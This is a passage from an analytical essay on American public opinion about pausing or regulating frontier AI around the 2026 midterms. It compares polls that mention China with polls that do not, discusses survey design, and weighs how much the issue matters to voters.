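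It is even harder to tell from these results what voters think of AI. Many of the ads didn't mention AI, and in New York both leading candidates wanted safety rules. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #85* that 56% of voters in one poll called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but more named other issues, such as the cost of living and corruption. They consider AI's effect on the congressional results unclear, even though their organization, the Center for AI Safety, has an interest in claiming a victory.

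Local ballot measures are better evidence because voters decide a question about AI directly. The industry lost 40 of 41 measures on data centers across ten states, according to Gage. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats. But a person can vote against a data center because of noise or higher electricity bills and still want American companies to train stronger models elsewhere. No ballot included a question about whether to pause frontier AI, or whether to do so if China kept going.

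### A pause bill in the new Congress

Democrats won both the House and the Senate (Inquisitr, *Trump's super PAC MAGA Inc. spent $471 million in midterms Republicans lost*, 2026), so from January 2027 they can give a pause bill hearings and a House vote. They can't pass one without Republicans, because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate and Trump could veto whatever got through.

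Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats won 215 House seats in 2024, so a net gain of 40 would give them 255. Even if all 255 voted for a pause, an override would still need 35 House Republicans.

Public First tried to build this kind of cross-party support by backing Republicans who favored AI safeguards, but most of them lost. The swing that gave Democrats control also kept out some Republicans who might have helped them override a veto of a testing or disclosure law. Those Republicans might not have supported a pause. Anthropic, the network's largest known donor, opposes a unilateral pause, so the best-funded campaign for AI regulation has little reason to elect people who would vote for the Sanders–Casar bill.

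Leading the Future told Curi that anyone serious about AI safety should be building a broad coalition, since regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The point is fair, but the network also needs a broad coalition for the law it wants, a federal override of state AI rules. That law now needs the agreement of Democratic leaders in both chambers, who can demand safety rules in return. The network therefore has a reason to bargain, though it may prefer to wait. It has just over $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028.

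## What polls show when China is mentioned and when it is not

The elections did not settle what Americans think about slowing AI, but pollsters have asked about it more directly. In most of their surveys, about two-thirds of Americans or more want AI to develop more slowly or under stricter conditions, and the cautious answer is usually still the more popular one when the question mentions China. But pollsters have mentioned China far more often in questions about regulation than in questions about a pause. None of the polls described here asked whether the United States should stop training stronger models while China continued, although the Sanders–Casar bill could require this.

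### Too fast, but how much slower?

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Trump had just refused a slowdown, and Sanders had introduced his bill that week. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. The share who thought it was developing too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

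The answer was almost the same in February, before the summer's break-ins and resignations, when Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63%. The comparison is rough, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll took a position. If Pew's unsure respondents had divided like the rest, 75% would have said "too quickly", and the September result would look like a decline. The two polls provide no evidence that the alarming events of 2026 made many more people favor caution.

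Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might be satisfied by Anthropic's 14-day wait or might want a permanent ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published six days after Amodei's September appeal, reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which suggests that the public was closer to Amodei's position than to Sanders's.

A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found more support for stopping when it surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. The same share thought that developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible.

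The institute published these results three days before it released its statement against superintelligence, and its president, Max Tegmark, overstated them. Hardin quotes him saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 64% was already a clear majority, but he seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100, which also counts as opponents the 31% who wanted neither full speed nor a halt, or had no opinion.

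Support for an immediate pause is also less clear than it looks, because 73% in the same survey favored "slow, heavily regulated" development. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% endorsed both an immediate pause and slow development, which are different policies. Some may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterward, while others probably agreed with anything that sounded careful.

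### One ban, two alternatives

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group whose reports emphasize public support for binding safety rules, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies, whose exact wording is in its *AI Toplines* (2026). One option was a ban that would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until research proved that they would be safe. This is close to what the 2023 pause letter meant by a freeze, but with no fixed end date.

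Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by a wide margin, but they preferred "regulatory guardrails" (mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models) to the ban by a similar margin. The first number in each pair is support for the ban.

| Choice offered | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |
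| Ban or guardrails | 21–66 | 26–64 | 18–69 | 19–66 |

Support for the same freeze fell by 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to guardrails. Neither question mentioned China. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) interprets the first result mainly as a rejection of unregulated AI. That seems right, but the wording of both questions was slanted. One favored guardrails, which would have to prevent AI "from evading human control", so respondents who took that option at face value could expect the safety of a freeze and stronger models too. Supporters of a freeze think nobody yet knows how to build such guardrails. The other question favored the freeze, because the no-regulation option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Speaker Johnson, who accepts some guardrails, does not go that far.

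In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. At least 48% must have both agreed with this and preferred guardrails to a ban. These views are compatible because a person can accept companies training the next model and still want them to stop short of a superhuman one. The 2025 statement called for roughly that, and the polls show much more support for it than for a freeze on today's frontier.

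Support also depends on the kind of ban. Respondents to a poll by the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, preferred regulation to a ban on further research by 62% to 18%, according to an article carried by The Greek Courier (2026). That is close to the AI Policy Institute's result. But when Searchlight asked people to choose between a ban and unregulated development, only 30% chose the ban and 34% chose unregulated development. In the AI Policy Institute's equivalent question, the ban led by 46 points. That ban was temporary and applied only to stronger systems, whereas Searchlight's sounds like the end of AI research. Different samples may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

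Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal shortly after its sponsors announced it in September 2026. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported temporarily pausing advanced AI and permanently prohibiting superintelligence. The question combined the two policies, so voters who supported only one could not say so. It also did not offer guardrails as an alternative. A senator running against the bill certainly would, so the 68% figure is little help in predicting how that contest would go.

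### Rules, speed and a Chinese lead

A second group of polls asked whether people would give something up for safety. In spring 2025 Gallup ran one with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the greatest possible speed even if that meant fewer rules. The result is more believable because a sponsor worried about losing to China had little reason to want it. Still, a respondent could accept slower progress without being willing to let China overtake the United States.

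Fox News mentioned China as a reason for speed in a December 2025 poll question. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress "to stay ahead of countries like China". Respondents were not told that the United States would lose its lead by being careful.

In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI rules that might cede the lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred the stricter rules despite that risk. More Republicans favored the rules than opposed them. In March 2025, the company had asked about rules that would make American firms less competitive globally, and majorities in every party supported them. Republican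 support may have been weaker in 2026 because the question named China, because Trump had spent a year attacking AI regulation, or for some other reason.

Searchlight's results were similar, with about two-thirds of respondents wanting regulation for safety and privacy even if it slowed American AI compared with China's. The AI Policy Institute's poll, which referred only to "foreign competitors", found that 69% preferred a focus on safety review and 19% a focus on helping companies develop AI quickly. Democrats chose safety review by 74% to 18%, and Republicans by 62% to 23%.

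These answers contradict Johnson's claim that regulation would make the US lose the race, or at least show that most voters would accept that risk. But the questions were about reviews and rules, which risk much less of the American lead than a freeze would.

The poll result least favorable to a slowdown comes from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, which asked the same people twice. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% still wanted limits and 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible. The lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17. The poll is undated but probably a few years old, since it describes a 2022 White House document as a possible basis for future laws.

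The table arranges the results by how much each question revealed about China. Where it gives two numbers, the cautious choice comes first.

| What the question said about China | Choice offered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Immediate pause until AI is proven safe | 64% in favor | Future of Life Institute |
| Nothing | Pause advanced AI and prohibit superintelligence | 68% in favor | Common Dreams |
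| Nothing | Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63–17 | AI Policy Institute |
| Nothing | Temporary ban, or guardrails | 21–66 | AI Policy Institute |
| Nothing, but safety costs speed | Keep safety rules, or develop AI as fast as possible | 80–9 | Vigers and Lall |
| Speed keeps the US ahead of countries like China | Careful development, or rapid development | about 80–20 | Balara |
| China might lead the world in AI | Limits on AI development, or the fastest possible development | 50–33 | America's New Majority Project |
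| China continues while the US pauses | Unilateral pause | Not asked in these polls | |
| China pauses too | Verified mutual pause | Not asked in these polls | |

The AI Policy Institute's question about international standards came closest to the last two rows. The institute asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI, and quoted opponents who said this could slow progress while China continued "without restrictions". Respondents supported the idea by 55% to 26%, with Democrats at 55% and Republicans at 49%. That is a wide margin after such a direct statement of the China argument. But the result is little evidence of how respondents would view inspectors in Chinese data centers, because the question was about standards and its argument in favor was about coordinating with allies.

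The public would probably want those inspectors. In the New Majority poll, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. That distrust is a good reason to reject a treaty based on promises, but Ronald Reagan insisted on verification for the same reason. Americans do not reject arms control treaties on principle. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a University of Maryland survey in which majorities of both parties favored an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

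### What only an experiment can separate

Comparing these polls cannot show how much mentioning China matters. Gallup's cautious option and Fox's both got about 80%, but the two polls had different samples, dates and choices. A survey experiment avoids this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of one question. The groups differ only by chance, so a large enough gap between their answers must come from the wording.

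Suppose a pollster asks two groups of 1,000 about a pause, mentions China to only one of them, and gets support near 60%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√[0.6 × 0.4 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)] ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

At the usual 95% level, a gap has to exceed 1.96 times this amount, or about 4.3 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

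Real polls need a bigger gap because pollsters give some respondents more weight to make the sample resemble the country, which makes the results less precise. AP-NORC reports a margin of error of 2.9 points for its 2,140 adults, compared with 2.1 points for a simple random sample of that size. With the same loss of precision, the experiment would need a gap of about 5.9 points.

The 16-point drop in the New Majority poll is well beyond either threshold for samples of that size, but the poll had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China. Some respondents may have changed their answer because they guessed that the pollster wanted them to. Others may have repeated their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide part of the effect of mentioning China. If the Future of Life Institute's figure of 64% support for an immediate pause also fell by 16 points, it would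 be 48%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that the effect on support for general limits also applies to a pause.

One randomized experiment did test arguments about an arms race with China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the experiment, which was part of a 2018 survey by researchers then at Oxford. Some respondents read an article saying that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Another group read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. A third read a similar warning from Stephen Hawking that appealed to common humanity, and a control group read no article. All respondents then said how much they agreed with spending more on military AI and with cooperating with China.

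The message about staying ahead of China had little effect. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more military spending by 27% in relative terms, not by 27 percentage points. Hawking's warning had no clear effect, although its argument was nearly the same, which is a reason for caution about the Musk result. People also saw less conflict between cooperation and military investment than politicians usually do. Among those who wanted cooperation, 29% also wanted more military investment.

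This is useful evidence that the China argument may persuade fewer voters than its promoters expect. But it cannot show the effect of mentioning China in a poll, because all four groups first read that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. People who had just read that may have learned little from another article about it. The survey is also eight years old and asked about military spending, not a pause.

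*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 study in seven countries, used a conjoint design, in which respondents compare policy packages whose features the researchers vary at random. Americans preferred rules run by government to rules run by companies, but the researchers did not vary what China would do.

After the 2023 pause letter, YouGov asked about a six-month pause in more than one framing and found 58% to 61% in favor, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Even with 1,000 people in each group, a three-point gap could easily be chance. Rethink Priorities (2023) then asked 2,444 adults a similar question, but said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter instead of more than 1,000, and found 51% support. The number of signers mentioned may have affected support, though the two firms' methods also differed.

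The missing experiment would be easy to run. A pollster could ask three groups of 1,000 people about an American pause, telling the first nothing about China, the second that China would continue, and the third that China would also stop and admit inspectors. Groups of that size would clearly show an effect as large as the one in the New Majority poll. They would also show the difference between support for unilateral and mutual restraint, which is what most of the argument in Washington is about.

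### Who Americans think is ahead

People who make the China argument assume that the United States has a lead to lose, but most Americans do not believe that it does. In a survey conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026, only 12% of adults thought the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI (Pew Research Center, 2026). Another 36% thought China was ahead, 18% called the two about equal, and 33% weren't sure.

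Measurements put the best US models some three to seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Respondents may have been thinking of Chinese factories and robots, where the comparison is different. Neither Trump's statement that the country is "leading by a lot" nor Amodei's plan to slow down by the size of the lead matches what most voters believe. A person who thinks China is already ahead might see a unilateral pause as falling further behind and a mutual pause as agreeing to stay second, or might decide that the race is going badly anyway and that safety is worth more. The poll does not show which reaction is more common.

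Most Americans say U.S. leadership in AI is important, but how much they seem to care depends on the scale and on which answers are counted. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes the answer as a "resounding yes" because 72% of 2,000 adults rated its importance at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Pew found that 43% called it extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important. Together these make 77%, close to RAND's figure, so the two surveys mostly agree. RAND's 72% includes lukewarm answers that Pew's 43% leaves out. The 37% who chose 10 in RAND's survey are better evidence of strong feeling.

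People rate competing with China as less important than other goals for AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, but slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Labow notes that the parties differed sharply on competing with China, though not on human control.

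The New Majority poll tested the third premise of the China argument almost directly. In it, 43% of respondents (47% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats) agreed that a Chinese Communist Party that led the world in AI would be a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development in the United States. This was the most common answer, but fewer than half of the public accepted the strongest part of Amodei's and Bessent's case.

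Fear of China also produces support for export controls. The AI Policy Institute found that 64% favored export controls on AI for China, Russia and other adversaries, including 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats. In a separate poll of 1,023 likely voters that month, 64% wanted to restrict advanced chip sales when national security requires it and 25% wanted to maximize exports (AI Policy Institute, *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*, 2026). Engagious (2026) tested messages in discussion groups that August and found conservatives more worried than liberals about China getting control of chips. Of Slotkin's three pauses, the embargo therefore seems the easiest to sell to Republican voters as well as to Congress.

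### Sponsors, easy agreement and knowledge

Most organizations that pay for AI polls have policy goals. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, polled 1,978 registered voters in November 2025, when Republicans were trying again to override state AI laws. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reports that 75% wanted a single national AI policy and that 69% would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the AI race. Seven months later, the AI Policy Institute reported that only 16% would bar states from regulating AI.

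These numbers are closer than they look, because the institute also offered a middle option, under which states could regulate until Congress passed a law, and 50% chose it. Adding the 16% gives 66% who would eventually accept national rules, not far from TechNet's 75%. The main disagreement is about what should happen before Congress acts. TechNet's 69% is also weak evidence against a slowdown, because people can worry about China winning but fear losing control of AI more.

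Support for ordinary safety rules is believable partly because sponsors with opposing interests keep finding it in their polls. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll paid for by a coalition of artists, who want copyright protection. In CISSM's survey, people were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, yet majorities in both parties went on to support all five regulatory proposals under consideration in Congress. No comparable range of sponsors has tested support for a freeze.

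Statements that mention no drawbacks get the most agreement. Between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed with each of the AI Policy Institute's three statements about controlling AI, and agreement was highest for an "off switch" for the most powerful systems. People probably see little reason to oppose an off switch until someone explains its drawbacks or how it would work. When the institute included critics' objections to a proposal for government testing, support was 59%. The proposals differ, so wording explains only part of that gap.

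Researchers can check whether people tend to agree with any statement they are given by reversing the statement. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a study based on a long-running survey of American attitudes, included statements both supporting and opposing regulation that slows AI. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not vary the wording systematically, so the survey cannot precisely measure how much this tendency affected the answers.

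Most of the evidence suggests that people who know more about AI are more likely to want limits on it, which counts against the objection that people want limits only because they know little about AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that more knowledgeable people were more supportive of regulation, and the Future of Life Institute found that those who knew more wanted tighter safeguards. But RAND found that people more familiar with AI also thought American leadership more important. Greater knowledge therefore seems to strengthen both the desire for limits and the desire for American leadership, which the China argument treats as conflicting.

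People may also overestimate what they know. By June 2026, 68% of adults called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier (Gallup, 2026). Only 12% told Pew that month that the United States was ahead of China. Using chatbots teaches people little about training runs, export controls or inspections, and their opinions about a pause might change a good deal once a campaign explained these subjects.

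### Why a majority can be easy to ignore

Support matters less to a politician than salience, or how much an issue affects someone's vote. The news site The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters on AI's salience between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

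According to Jain, 25% of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two issues. About 2% expected extinction and did rank AI in their top two. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone hardly seems to make a person more likely to vote on it. Perhaps many respondents don't hold the belief very firmly, or don't think their vote would change the outcome.

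Jain thinks the danger remains theoretical until people see the effects in their own lives. Tests of campaign messages with 1,063 respondents support this. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which reports the tests, argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. This is a problem for supporters of a freeze, because the harms that mobilize people do not obviously call for one. A worker who fears automation might want retraining or a tax on AI companies, and a parent might want rules for chatbots.

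A rough calculation shows that a member of Congress might gain few votes from public opinion on AI. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House race, 6% of them treat AI as a top issue, and one in ten of those, or 1,800 voters, would switch candidates over it. If three-quarters of them reward the more cautious candidate, that candidate gains 1,350 votes and loses 450, a net gain of 900, or 0.3% of the total. The 6% comes from a poll, but the other numbers are guesses. Still, a super PAC could easily take 900 votes from a candidate, and public support for AI rules wouldn't protect the candidate from ads on another subject, like those attacking Alex Bores.

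Voters who do care have no obvious party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, but 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. An NBC News poll in March had found the same distrust, and 57% of voters thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, according to The Washington Times (2026). Stanford HAI (2026) also reports that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. A woman in one of Engagious's groups asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Someone like her might tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules but expect little from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

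Democrats who hope to run for president in 2028 avoided Sanders' call for a pause that summer, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). The pollster Adam Carlson called this "a big strategic error". Responses to the AI Policy Institute's two ban questions suggest that the Democrats had a reason to avoid it. A candidate who proposes a freeze is on the side that 63% chose if the opponent defends having no rules at all, but on the side that only 21% chose if the opponent proposes guardrails.

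Candidates in the midterms moved faster on data centers, which voters can see from the road, than on a pause in frontier training. Axios cites a Fox News poll in which 70% opposed a data center in their community. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed to new ones in their area, but its poll offered a neutral option, which 30% chose. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed. Local councils can also stop a data center without considering how China will respond, so voters' anger can lead to a decision within months, while a pause on frontier training needs the agreement of Congress, the president and probably Beijing.

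The China argument is useful in Washington for reasons unrelated to its popularity. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that officials know you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The 2025 vote on state AI laws was an exception because the opposition was so well organized. When few voters are paying attention, a legislator can repeat the argument with little political risk, even if most constituents would reject it when asked.

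It is uncertain whether AI's salience rose in the autumn of 2026. In a poll reported by the Center for AI Safety after the election, 56% called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote. This is hard to compare with The Argument's 6%, because The Argument made people choose two issues, while a voter can call any number of things a major factor. Polls that did not make people rank issues found high numbers well before the autumn. In May, 77% of voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*.

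More voters may well name AI as a top issue now, since The Argument polled them in June, before the summer's break-ins became public and before September's calls for a slower pace. Measuring the change would require asking the same question again. Even if the share had doubled since June, it would be only 12%, and many of those voters might be thinking of jobs or electricity bills.
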